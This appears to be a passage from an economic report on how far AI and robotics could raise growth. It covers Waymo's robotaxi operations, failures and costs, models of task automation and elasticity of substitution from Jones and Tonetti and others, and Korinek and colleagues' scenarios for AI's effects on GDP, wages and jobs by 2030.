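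An engineer can type a request for a tornado, a wrong-way truck or an elephant in the road, and the simulator generates what the car's sensors would record. It can also generate this sensor data from ordinary dashcam footage. It can rerun a real drive with a different decision, for example to find out whether a car that gave way could safely have kept going. Such reruns are on the third rung of Pearl's ladder of causation, which is imagining how things would have gone otherwise.

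Waymo now uses a general world model, as critics can fairly point out. But engineers use it as a simulator during development, so the car doesn't need to be able to simulate an elephant while it drives. Waymo's announcement also doesn't say how much the simulator has improved the driving. A generated flood can look right and still behave wrongly, and more than two months after Waymo introduced the simulator, its cars were still driving into floodwater and roadworks.

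### Maps, limits and remote staff

| What a human driver does | What partly replaces it at Waymo |
|---|---|
| Reads an unfamiliar road | A detailed map that engineers make in advance |
| Recognises conditions that are too dangerous | Limits on where and when the cars may drive |
| Makes sense of a confusing scene | Remote staff who answer the car's questions |
| Learns from a near miss | Engineers who update the software in every car |

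On the day of the flood, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood, while it was still developing a permanent fix. This removed most of the danger without improving the software's understanding of water.

Regulators can also limit where driverless cars operate. New California rules let local emergency officials declare temporary zones that the cars must leave and may not enter, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

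Remote staff help with some of the situations that the maps and limits don't cover. The software sends them a question and can use or reject their answer. They don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. Waymo's *Advice, not control* reports that about 70 of them were on duty at a time in February 2026 for 3,000 cars, or one person for every 43 cars. That is roughly 11,800 hours of staff time a week for about 400,000 rides, or less than two minutes a ride. About half of these people work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

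*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) found that none of the seven companies that answered questions about their remote staff would disclose how often they step in. But Waymo reports data on this to California's regulator. Its remote staff helped its cars there 161,824 times between July and September 2026, or about once every 206 miles, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That is about four times per 100 rides. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so for now the need for help grows with the distance driven.

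Remote help can also introduce errors. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker.

### Roadworks

Waymo's worst failures of 2026 happened at freeway roadworks and are the critics' best evidence. On 11 and 19 April, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the May cases to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles, updated the software and made it easier for remote staff to help in construction zones.

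Even after the fix, three cars drove into a closure on another Bay Area freeway on 5 November, and the next day a car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. California banned Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, and the company then stopped freeway rides everywhere. Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles after its cars entered closed lanes 11 times, and it still had no final fix when Hale (2026) reported on the recall filing in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*.

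Roadworks are hard for this kind of system because they make the map wrong. The car has to infer from cones, signs and parked trucks how the workers have changed the road, which comes much closer to the causal reasoning and general knowledge that critics say AI lacks. Shared software makes the problem worse. One human driver's confusion doesn't usually spread to others, but cars running the same software can all make the same mistake, as seven did on one day.

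However, the failure only partly disrupted Waymo's service, which continued on ordinary streets. Waymo stopped freeway rides for about two months in the summer, and its California rides in July and August were about 9 percent below June's weekly rate. They then reached a record in September.

### Rides, costs and crashes

Waymo's weekly paid rides rose from 50,000 in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026 (Oh, 2026). Growth seems to have slowed since. The company had aimed for a million a week by the end of 2026 (Briefly, *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026*, 2026), but in November it still reported more than half a million.

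Waymo had about 4,500 cars by then, in 14 or 15 cities depending on the count, but they were concentrated in a few of them. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) cites a Bloomberg breakdown whose German version lists more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and only dozens in Denver. In California, the cars drove 47.9 percent of their third-quarter miles without a passenger.

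Even half a million trips a week is a small share of the occupation's work. A driver who makes two trips an hour for 40 hours a week completes 80, so these trips replace the work of roughly 6,000 full-time drivers. Hundreds of thousands of Americans drive taxis and ride-hailing cars.

Waymo has said little about what each car costs. In 2021 its then chief executive, John Krafcik, compared the price of a fully equipped car with that of a moderately equipped Mercedes S-Class, which sold for more than $110,000. ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026) reports that a cheaper model called the Ojai is now replacing some of the older Jaguars, with about 300 in service by August 2026. The Chinese company Baidu priced its RT6 robotaxi at about 200,000 yuan (less than $30,000) in 2024.

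The best evidence on safety comes from Waymo's own researchers. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared the company's crash rate over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with that of human drivers in the same cities, on similar roads and in similar vehicles. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with the federal regulator, and calculated the human rate from crash and mileage data. Waymo had 85 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse, and 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections (confidence interval 87 to 99 percent).

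The difference is so large that imperfect matching probably doesn't explain it. But the data predate Waymo's public freeway service, which opened in November 2025, and freeways are where the cars have since done worst. The data also cover too few miles to show much about deaths. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have caused about one over the same distance. In a newer count that includes all contact, however minor, Waymo had 6.0 collisions per million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest of the seven quarters on record. That count has no human comparison.

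### From demonstration to service

Google began the project in 2009. By October 2010 its cars had covered 140,000 miles with only occasional human control, and many people inferred that the hard part was over. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use the technology within five years. In 2018 Waymo announced plans for up to 20,000 Jaguars, which it thought could make a million trips a day. In late 2026 Waymo makes a little over 70,000 trips a day. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted in 2019 that the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.

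Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020, ten years after the early demonstrations. It spent most of that decade learning to handle rare situations. The effort to develop driverless taxis also includes its rivals' failures. The number of companies with California permits to test cars with a safety driver has fallen from 58 to 36, according to the California State Assembly, and Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost its driverless permits.

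Tesla has tried to avoid much of this engineering by using cameras without lidar or detailed maps of each city, and by training its driving network on video from customers' cars. If the method works, one system should eventually drive almost anywhere, making it more general than Waymo's, but Tesla has been slower to remove human supervision. It began carrying robotaxi passengers in Austin in June 2025, nearly five years after Waymo opened its Phoenix service, and at first put an employee in the front seat. Markey's office noted in 2026 that Tesla's Full Self-Driving software for ordinary customers still needed constant human supervision, and that Tesla's remote staff could take control of a robotaxi at up to 10 mph. According to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), Waymo says its remote staff have never moved a car on public roads, although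 some could make a stopped one creep forward at 2 mph.

### The price of another city, road or vehicle

How far Waymo's success extends to other work depends on how much of the engineering carries over. Most of it carries over from one city to another. Waymo served six metropolitan areas in February 2026 and has added eight or nine since. Work in a new city still starts with mapping and specialist drivers at the wheel, as AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) describes, but paid rides can begin within months of mapping.

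Freeways were much harder, although the cars and the cities were the same, because they have a different mixture of speeds, hazards and closures. Heavy trucks are a further step because they brake and turn differently. Waymo put its truck programme aside in 2023 to concentrate on taxis. California's new rules require 500,000 test miles at each phase for heavy vehicles, compared with 50,000 for light ones, according to California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. The similarity of the driving situations is therefore a better guide to how hard expansion will be than distance is.

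### Repeating the work for other occupations

Waymo had raised $11.1 billion by 2024 (Sacra, 2026) and raised another $16 billion in February 2026, $13 billion of it from Alphabet (Claims Journal, 2026). The total of about $27 billion is only a rough guide to the cost of automating one occupation, because it includes money for buying cars and money not yet spent but leaves out what Google spent in the first decade and what failed competitors lost.

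Suppose 400 of the 850 or more occupations in the O\*NET database are mainly physical. Automating all of them separately at $27 billion each would cost about $11 trillion, more than a third of a year's American GDP. If each doubling of the number of automated occupations cut the cost of the next by 20 percent, as is common in manufacturing, the total would be about $2.3 trillion. Spread over 20 years, that is $115 billion a year, which the technology industry could afford.

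The more serious obstacle is that many occupations are too small to quickly recover the cost of a separate system. Work outside offices accounts for about 39 percent of American jobs, or roughly 60 million. Spread across 400 occupations, that is an average of 150,000 workers each, who together earn $7.5 billion a year if each makes $50,000. A machine that took over half the work would save at most $3.75 billion a year, before the cost of building and supervising the machines. Recovering $27 billion would take at least seven years, and much longer in occupations below the average size. If each system cost $4 billion, it could take little more than a year. These estimates could be off by a factor of several, and selling worldwide would shorten the time needed. Still, building a separate system for each occupation seems to suit driving, warehouse work and a few other large fields, while covering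 the rest depends on making each new system much cheaper.

### General-purpose robot models

Robotics companies hope to reduce the cost by training a single model on data from many robots and tasks, then adapting it to each job. There is some evidence that this works. In 2023 Google DeepMind and more than 30 academic laboratories pooled data from 22 kinds of robot in a project called Open X-Embodiment. In tests at several laboratories, a model trained on the pooled data succeeded about 50 percent more often, on average, than the methods those laboratories had developed for their own robots.

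Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, reported that it could adapt its π0 model to a variety of new tasks with one to 20 hours of demonstrations. In 2025 it tested a successor, π0.5, on tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Once the training data covered about 100 homes, π0.5 did about as well in a new home as a model trained on data from that home. This resembles Waymo's experience with cities, but Physical Intelligence needed far less data before expansion became easy. These results are from 2023 to 2025, so such models can do at least this much now. Waymo's switch to a simulator that builds on a general video model also suggests that general models can replace some specialised engineering.

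None of these tests measured the reliability that a paying customer would need, which Waymo took ten years to reach after its first impressive demonstrations. Suppose a general model lets a cleaning robot attempt 20 tasks an hour and succeed at 90 percent of them. If a remote worker needs five minutes to sort out each of the two failures an hour, one worker can look after six robots. At 99 percent success, one worker can look after 60.

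A company could start selling a towel-folding robot long before it was as reliable as driving requires, because failing to fold a towel harms nobody. Care for frail patients, roofing and electrical work allow much less room for error. In other respects driving was unusually easy to automate, because roads have written rules and look broadly alike, and the car has to avoid touching anything. A robot that has to handle objects meets far more variety, and for many occupations it has nothing like the millions of miles of recorded driving to learn from.

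## How much growth partial automation can produce

If general-purpose robots stay unreliable for some years, AI could take over driving, routine customer support and much of programming while people still roofed houses and nursed the sick. The resulting growth would depend on how well cheap driving and software can make up for scarce roofers and nurses, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Much of their disagreement about AI and growth is about the size of σ and how quickly machines take over new tasks.

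### Why plentiful tasks stop mattering

The elasticity, σ, is the percentage by which people use more of one task, compared with the others, when its relative price falls by 1 percent. At σ = 1, the extra use offsets the lower price, so people keep spending the same share of their income on the task. Below 1, their use rises too little to offset the lower price, so they spend a smaller share on the task and put the savings into everything else.

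To add tasks up into output, economists use a special kind of average. If y is the quantity of each task and every task matters equally, output is

Y = ( average of y^((σ − 1)/σ) )^(σ/(σ − 1))

At σ = 0.5 this is the harmonic mean, which also gives the average speed over stretches of equal length. Suppose a driver covers two 50-kilometre stretches at 50 km/h, taking an hour on each. If the first stretch became instant, the second would still take an hour, so the average speed would only double.

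Whenever σ is below 1, every task is a weak link in this sense. Output stays finite even if all the tasks but one are free, because the remaining task limits it. At σ = 1 or above, this limit disappears and a single free task would make output infinite. Email is free and output is still finite, which is an informal reason to think σ is below 1.

### Making half of all tasks free

Start with an economy in which people do every task, and let a share β of the tasks become free. The free tasks drop out of the average, which multiplies output by (1 − β)^(−σ/(1 − σ)). The people who used to do them can also move to the remaining tasks, so each of those gets 1/(1 − β) times as many workers. Together the two effects multiply output by

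(1 − β)^(−1/(1 − σ))

| Share of tasks that become free | σ = 0.3, workers don't move | σ = 0.3, workers move | σ = 0.5, workers don't move | σ = 0.5, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 times | 1.03 times | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2.7 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 27 times | 10 times | 100 times |

In the table, when 90 percent of tasks are free, whether displaced workers move to other work makes a tenfold difference at either value of σ. The real effect would lie in between, since a translator who retrains as an electrician will be slower than an experienced one, at least for some years. Treating the automated tasks as free also overstates AI's effect, because building and powering the machines costs money.

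Even the largest estimates are of a one-time rise in the level of output. If the economy grew fourfold over 20 years because half of all tasks became free, that would add about 7 percentage points to yearly growth during those years. Growth would then fall back to the rate at which people improve at the other half. Faster growth lasts only if machines keep taking over more tasks.

### Free software, and free office work

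In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply the same reasoning to the actual economy, where machines already do many tasks. They measure a group of tasks by its share s of GDP and assume that no workers or machines move when the group becomes free. Output then rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Many people expect software to be one of the first industries that AI largely automates. It accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP. If AI did everything the software industry does now, at no cost and in unlimited amounts, the country would be 2 percent richer at σ = 0.5 and less than 1 percent richer at σ = 0.3. Spread over five years, that gain would be modest.

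But the calculation leaves out what people would do with the free software. A hospital might use it to schedule scans, or a carmaker to run a robot. Software would then take over tasks in other industries, raising the share of free tasks above 2 percent. The example shows that producing more of today's software would have little effect, but it isn't a forecast of what coding agents will do to the economy.

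Jones and Tonetti also consider all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do with a computer. They estimate that it accounts for half of all pay, or a third of GDP. Making it free would raise GDP by about 19 percent at σ = 0.3 and by 50 percent at σ = 0.5. If the displaced workers all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already doing them, the gains would be about 48 and 100 percent. The usual presentation of this example understates the possible gain because it leaves half the labour force idle.

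Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a similar figure from an essay Jones published in summer 2026. In the essay's scenario, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19 percent. The formula gives that result at σ = 0.2, so Jones seems to have raised his estimate of how much work is cognitive and lowered σ, leaving the GDP gain almost unchanged.

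### How much past growth came from automation

Some of the evidence for a low σ comes from studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies, with a preferred elasticity of 0.3, and recent estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. They treat these as upper limits because a firm that buys more machines can also use them for new tasks, which makes substitution look easier than it is within a fixed set of tasks.

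Computers provide a more direct test. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If σ were above 1, the economy would spend a growing share of its income on computing as it became cheaper. The share of American business income that went to computers rose from 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, as firms found new uses for them, but it has fallen to 3.0 percent since 2000. New uses should push the share up, so the fall suggests that demand for more of the same computing is quite limited.

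Jones and Tonetti then ask how much of America's past growth came from machines taking over more tasks. In their model either a person or a machine can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. To find out which tasks machines did in each decade, they asked ChatGPT's research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks for each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one. By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did.

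When a firm first replaces a worker with a machine, the two cost about the same, so the switch itself adds almost nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving while the worker improves little. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

They also estimate what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. Productivity (output for a given amount of labour and machinery) grew by about 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023, and at least 87 percent of that growth would have disappeared without new automation. The tasks machines already did would have become so cheap that further improvements hardly mattered. This implies that an AI model that only gets better at the tasks it already does will eventually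 add very little to growth.

The 87 percent figure is fragile. It would be 57 percent at σ = 0.1. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti used σ = 0.5 and got 134 percent, meaning that productivity would have fallen without new automation. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde 2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, puts it at "around half". ChatGPT's estimates are the larger problem. If tasks really moved to machines at half the rate it reported, the minimum by which machines must have outpaced people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the method no longer shows that automation mattered much. Jones and Tonetti called these estimates the weak link of their paper and plan to improve them.

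### When growth would speed up

In the second half of their paper, Jones and Tonetti project future growth. Their model contains a feedback loop in which new ideas improve machines, machines take over more tasks, and the resulting rise in output pays for research that produces more ideas. Weak links slow each round of the loop. They ran the model under two scenarios. In one, AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950. In the other, machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, which is 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people improve, instead of 3.6.

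| Version | AI continues the historical pattern | Every industry improves like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026, σ = 0.5 | Income per person 4% above its old trend in 2040 and 19% in 2060 | Not simulated |
| March 2026, σ = 0.3 | 3% above trend in 2040 and 13% in 2060; growth of 2.5% a year by 2075 | Growth above 6% a year by 2030 and almost 10% by 2040 |
| Jones's slides, May 2026 | 4% above trend in 2040 and 15% in 2060 | Growth of 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040 |

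In the March version of the faster simulation, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Real income can't become infinite, so this means only that growth would speed up until something outside the model stopped it. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent a year, roughly double the usual US rate, so its durations are more useful than its dates. Growth reaches 10 percent about 20 years after machines everywhere start improving as fast as the simulation assumes, and income becomes infinite after about 40 years.

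The strength of the feedback depends mainly on σ and on x, the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Jones and Tonetti's rough formula for it is

(0.5 + x/(1 − σ)) / 3

where 0.5 is the percentage by which people improve at their tasks each year and 3 is the economy's initial growth rate. Above 1, growth accelerates without limit. The historical x of 1.7 gives almost exactly 1, and the computer industry's x of about 4 gives 2. At σ = 0.3 the dividing line is an x of 1.75, so nobody could measure the past precisely enough to say on which side of it the economy lies. But so close to the line growth changes very slowly either way, and the answer makes little difference to anyone alive today.

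Jones and Tonetti ran each simulation under three assumptions about how far automation goes. If machines eventually do every task, growth explodes in the long run. If people always keep about 3 percent of tasks, long-run growth is about 0.5 percent a year. If the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, the long-run result is between these two. Yet in the slower simulation, the three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years.

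### Which missing abilities matter, and for what

These economic models don't include world models, causal reasoning or continual learning. In them, machines take over a task when they can do it more cheaply than a person, whichever abilities they use. A Waymo car that relies on maps and remote staff counts as automation just as much as one that understood streets as people do would. A missing ability matters only to the extent that it leaves people doing tasks that are essential to output, so how much it matters depends on how large an impact is being considered.

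AI needs none of the abilities on the critics' list to have a modest impact, as the software example shows. For a substantial impact, with GDP 8 percent higher within five years, AI would have to make tasks worth about 7 percent of GDP free at σ = 0.5, or 16 percent at σ = 0.3, if displaced workers added nothing elsewhere. That is between a fifth and a half of all cognitive work. If a quarter of cognitive work became free, roughly the ceiling Patel set in 2025 for AI without further progress, GDP would rise by about 4 percent at σ = 0.3 and 9 percent at σ = 0.5 even if displaced workers stayed idle, which would be a substantial impact at the higher value.

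The necessity premise is strongest for an extreme impact. Making all cognitive work free over ten years would add about 2 points to yearly growth at σ = 0.3 if displaced workers stayed idle. In the most favourable of the earlier cases, where σ = 0.5 and every displaced worker moved to other work, it would add 7 points. That would bring growth close to 10 percent, but only for a decade. Going further would require machines to do the work still left to people.

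Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for decades, such as looking after a confused dementia patient at night, replacing the wiring in an old building, teaching kindergarten, closing a sensitive business deal and playing professional sport. Rewiring needs reliable perception and skilled hands. Closing a sensitive deal is unrepeatable work, and Patel thinks AI needs continual learning for work of that kind. The critics may well be right that machines can't do most of these tasks without the missing abilities or a great deal of separate engineering for each job.

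However, an extreme impact doesn't require machines to do all of these tasks. In the faster simulation, growth reaches about 10 percent while people still do some of the work. If machines do 81 percent of tasks at the start and take over 4 percent of the remainder each year, the human share falls from 19 percent to less than 9 percent in 20 years, and the simulated rate rises over time. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) gives a similar requirement, that AI must remove "the vast majority" of the weak links. A missing ability would rule out an extreme impact if it kept machines from doing half of the remaining human work, but not, at least for a long time, if it kept them only from kindergarten teaching and professional sport.

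### Is σ really so low?

The gains are much larger if σ is higher. At σ = 0.7, the top of the recent estimates, making all cognitive work free would multiply GDP by about 2.6 even if nobody moved to other work, compared with 1.19 at σ = 0.3.

People can also get around a bottleneck without automating it. When a video call replaces a business trip, pilots are no longer a weak link for that meeting, even though flying hasn't been automated. Similarly, programmers give AI a whole chain of steps, including one it does badly, to avoid stopping for that step. Such rearrangements take time, which suggests that substitution is easier over decades than over a few years. Jones and Tonetti's model has a fixed list of tasks, such as tilling the soil, and can represent new ways of doing them but not ways of avoiding them.

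The historical estimates give good reason to doubt a very high σ. If σ were 0.75, the other sources of productivity growth, including people's own improvement at their tasks, would have had to shrink by at least 4.3 percent a year since 1950 to explain why the country didn't grow faster, which is hard to believe. This argument is less secure than it looks because it relies on ChatGPT's estimates of past automation, but a value between 0.2 and 0.6 seems most likely.

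### Research aimed at the bottlenecks

Dominic Coey accepts the idea of weak links but thinks Jones and Tonetti's model includes little that is specific to AI. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) proposes several changes to the January draft, the first of which concerns research. In the model, a new idea improves machines at every task in fixed proportions. In reality, as a human task becomes scarcer, it costs more and a company can earn more by automating it, so research should go to the weak links.

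The criticism is fair, but the incentive isn't new. Companies have always had reason to automate their most expensive work, and the 1.7 percent rate since 1950 already includes their efforts. Research on bottlenecks would have to become much more productive than it used to be, which may happen if AI does the research. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti tested a single permanent increase of 25 percent in research productivity and found that income after 20 years was 22 percent above its old trend instead of 4 percent. A fairly small change in how well AI does research therefore has a larger effect than most of the disputed differences in σ. This matters because Anthropic's October assessment found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as before, although faster progress in AI models isn't the same as faster progress in every field.

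Markets may also direct automation to the wrong tasks. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which machines learn a task from data that firms produce by doing it. Each firm ignores its data's value to others. When tasks are strong complements, firms therefore move too few machines early on into tasks with little data. A planner would move more, to speed up learning at the bottlenecks. The model supports Coey's view that directing effort at bottlenecks would help, but casts doubt on his expectation that companies will do it well enough by themselves.

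Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model. People are the main drag on growth because their number rises slowly, whereas a company could copy digital workers as quickly as it could buy the chips. But digital workers relieve shortages only in the tasks they can do. A billion software engineers in data centres would make software plentiful, as in the 2 percent example, but would not ease the shortage of electricians. Adding digital workers makes a large difference only if they can do most of the remaining work, which is what the critics and the optimists disagree about.

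His most useful proposal, at least for the next few years, is that people and machines might share a task. In Jones and Tonetti's model, either a person or a machine does each task, and better computers never make people better at human tasks. Yet the software company's AI assistant raised its support agents' output by about 15 percent without replacing them. If AI could do the same for electricians, perhaps by finding faults from a photograph, it would strengthen a weak link directly. In the extreme case where everything else is plentiful, a 15 percent gain in the remaining human tasks raises total output by the full 15 percent. AI doesn't have to be able to do the job alone for this to work, so this route to growth requires the fewest abilities that AI lacks.

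### Faster automation

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, expects faster growth than Jones does. After hearing Jones speak at the forecasting conference Manifest, he argued that growth would reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario. He expects robots that can do general labour as well as a typical person around the end of this decade. He points out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early for general-purpose AI to show up in them.

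McCluskey is partly right that σ will stop mattering once the weak links are no longer human. If robots did all the labour, energy or minerals would become the scarce input, and σ would determine how much that scarcity limited output, as it does for labour now. But robots could build more power stations, whereas nobody can quickly produce more people. Some natural resources can't be expanded this way, and those would remain weak links.

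McCluskey's forecast depends on robots. He extends METR's trend in the length of software tasks to physical work, arguing that robot software now learns about as well as people do and mainly needs more computing and data. Waymo took ten years to go from demonstration to public service, which is evidence against so quick a transition. Robot models that adapt quickly to new tasks support his forecast, though their reliability is unproven. If his robots arrive by 2030, Jones and Tonetti's dates will be too late even if their formula is right, because machines would be taking over the remaining human tasks far faster than 4 percent a year.

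### How long is the tail of hard tasks?

The arguments about speed are partly about tasks that nobody has tried to automate yet. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank tasks by complexity, which they suggest measuring by how much computing a machine needs to do them. In their model, the maximum complexity of the tasks machines can do rises exponentially, as computing power has. The outcome then depends on how many tasks there are at each level of complexity.

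If task complexity has an upper limit, machines eventually reach it and can then do everything. Korinek and Suh give a reason to expect a limit. The human brain has finite computing power, so the tasks people can do should be finite in complexity too. If there is no limit and enough tasks are highly complex (a thick tail), people always have work and wages can rise forever. In their simulations, full automation within five to 20 years makes growth about ten times as fast as under business as usual, while wages collapse.

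They also show that output can take off before machines can do everything. Suppose the economy's machines can do nine times as much work as its people. If this combined work is spread evenly over all tasks, people's share covers one tenth of them. If machines can do only 85 percent of tasks, there are too few people for the rest, and the shortage limits output. If machines can do 95 percent, there are more than enough people for the rest, and some of them do tasks that machines could do. Labour then no longer limits output, which grows as fast as firms can add machines.

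That lasts only while automation stays ahead of the growth in machines. If the number of machines doubles, people's share of the work falls to about one nineteenth, and machines must be able to do nearly 95 percent of tasks to keep labour from becoming scarce again. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation. In one of their scenarios, AI quickly automates office work, but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse at first, then recover once firms have built enough machines to make labour scarce again.

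In Farboodi and colleagues' model, machines can eventually do everything, but people go on doing some tasks because machines have little data on them and remain expensive. The human share of tasks falls according to a power law, so each halving takes longer than the last, whereas under Jones and Tonetti's historical pattern each halving takes about 40 years. When the number of machines can also grow, the model predicts that growth explodes within a finite time while wages stagnate.

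In their model, data from one task can also help automate others, as when a model trained on one job does better at a similar one. If chains of these links connect every task to every other, machines eventually do all the work, however low σ is. When the links are weak, a core of data-rich industries automates quickly while people still do most of the work elsewhere, rather like the contrast between software and roofing today. General competence would strengthen the links and so speed up automation of the remaining tasks. But in this model the economy could still automate them without it, slowly, by gathering data for each task.

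### Bottlenecks that no ability removes

Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang used the weak-links argument to support scepticism in *Why Transformative Artificial Intelligence is Really, Really Hard to Achieve*, a 2023 essay in the online magazine The Gradient. They argued that AI's hardest problems, including robotics and unwritten know-how, would limit its economic effect, and that social and legal obstacles would remain even if the technology improved. AI has since advanced much faster in mathematics and programming than many sceptics expected. This progress barely weakens their main argument, because mathematics and programming were never the scarcest parts of the economy.

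The essay does, however, combine two kinds of obstacle that have different implications for step 2 of the missing-ingredient argument. Some AI systems lack an ability, such as a robot that can't wire a house, and others lack permission, such as an AI judge or a radiology programme that may not report a scan without a doctor's signature. Korinek and Suh consider a society that chooses to reserve jobs of the second kind for people, and find that enough of them could keep wages rising even when machines can do everything. Conversable Economist adds land, natural resources and slow political and organisational change to the obstacles. Any of these could keep growth near 2 percent, where it has been for 150 years, even if AI had every ability on the critics' list. Slow growth in the 2030s would therefore be poor evidence that AI still lacked one of those abilities.

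## Scenarios to 2030 and the economic data so far

The three sizes of impact used since the beginning of this report come from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the Anthropic Institute, an arm of the AI company Anthropic. The paper estimates how three different amounts of AI would affect US output, wages and jobs by the start of 2030. It attaches no probabilities to the scenarios, which are only a way of comparing assumptions.

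### What goes into each scenario

The model sets σ at 0.5, so every task is a weak link. Korinek and colleagues leave out robotics, so AI affects only cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, and not jobs such as electrician, cook or driver. Cognitive occupations employ 62 percent of American workers.

| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
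|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI on those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| The same as a share of cognitive work | 6% | 19% | 48% |
| Gain in productivity where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work that it does without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |

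All three scenarios start from the same estimate for mid-2026. Judging by what people used Claude for at work, AI affected about 14 percent of tasks, and people used it for those tasks about a tenth of the time. It was therefore involved in about 1.4 percent of the economy's work. The extreme scenario requires that share to rise about twentyfold in three and a half years.

Whether AI replaces workers or assists them has little direct effect on productivity. It matters more for jobs and pay, because automation moves a task's whole wage bill to the owners of machines. People who lose cognitive jobs then have to look for other kinds of work. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in normal times, searching for a job outside one's occupational group is 17 percent as effective as searching within it. They lower this to 8 percent in the substantial scenario and 4 percent in the extreme one, partly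 because many people would be competing for jobs that employers hadn't yet created.

### Growth of 15 percent without robots

| Result at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with an economy without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
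| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

For comparison, growth during the dot-com boom peaked at 4.7 percent, in 1999. In the extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls by a quarter while GDP rises by a third. Total pay is therefore about what it would have been without AI, and owners of capital get the whole gain. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults, and the median outcome implied by the answers was close to the substantial scenario.

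The extreme scenario matters for the necessity premise because growth exceeds 10 percent a year, the standard for a transformation used here, even though AI does no physical work and people still do about half of cognitive work. Full generality would probably be enough for explosive growth, but in this model it isn't necessary.

But the burst of growth couldn't last. Once AI did all the cognitive work, which makes up 62 percent of all tasks, the physical tasks would hold back output.

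Much of the growth also comes from new machines. The model's rough formula for AI's effect on productivity is

productivity gain ≈ labour's share of income × share of tasks affected × how often people use AI × gain per task

The calculation uses the logarithm of the gain per task, which is 0.45 for a gain of 57 percent, so the substantial scenario gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent. The exact figure for the extreme scenario is 13.4 percent, less than half of the rise in GDP. Most of the rest comes from a capital stock 56 percent larger than it would be without AI. The stock without AI would be worth about three and a half years of GDP, so the extra machines and buildings would cost about two years of GDP, nearly all of it spent between mid-2026 and 2030. The United States normally invests around a fifth of its GDP each year.

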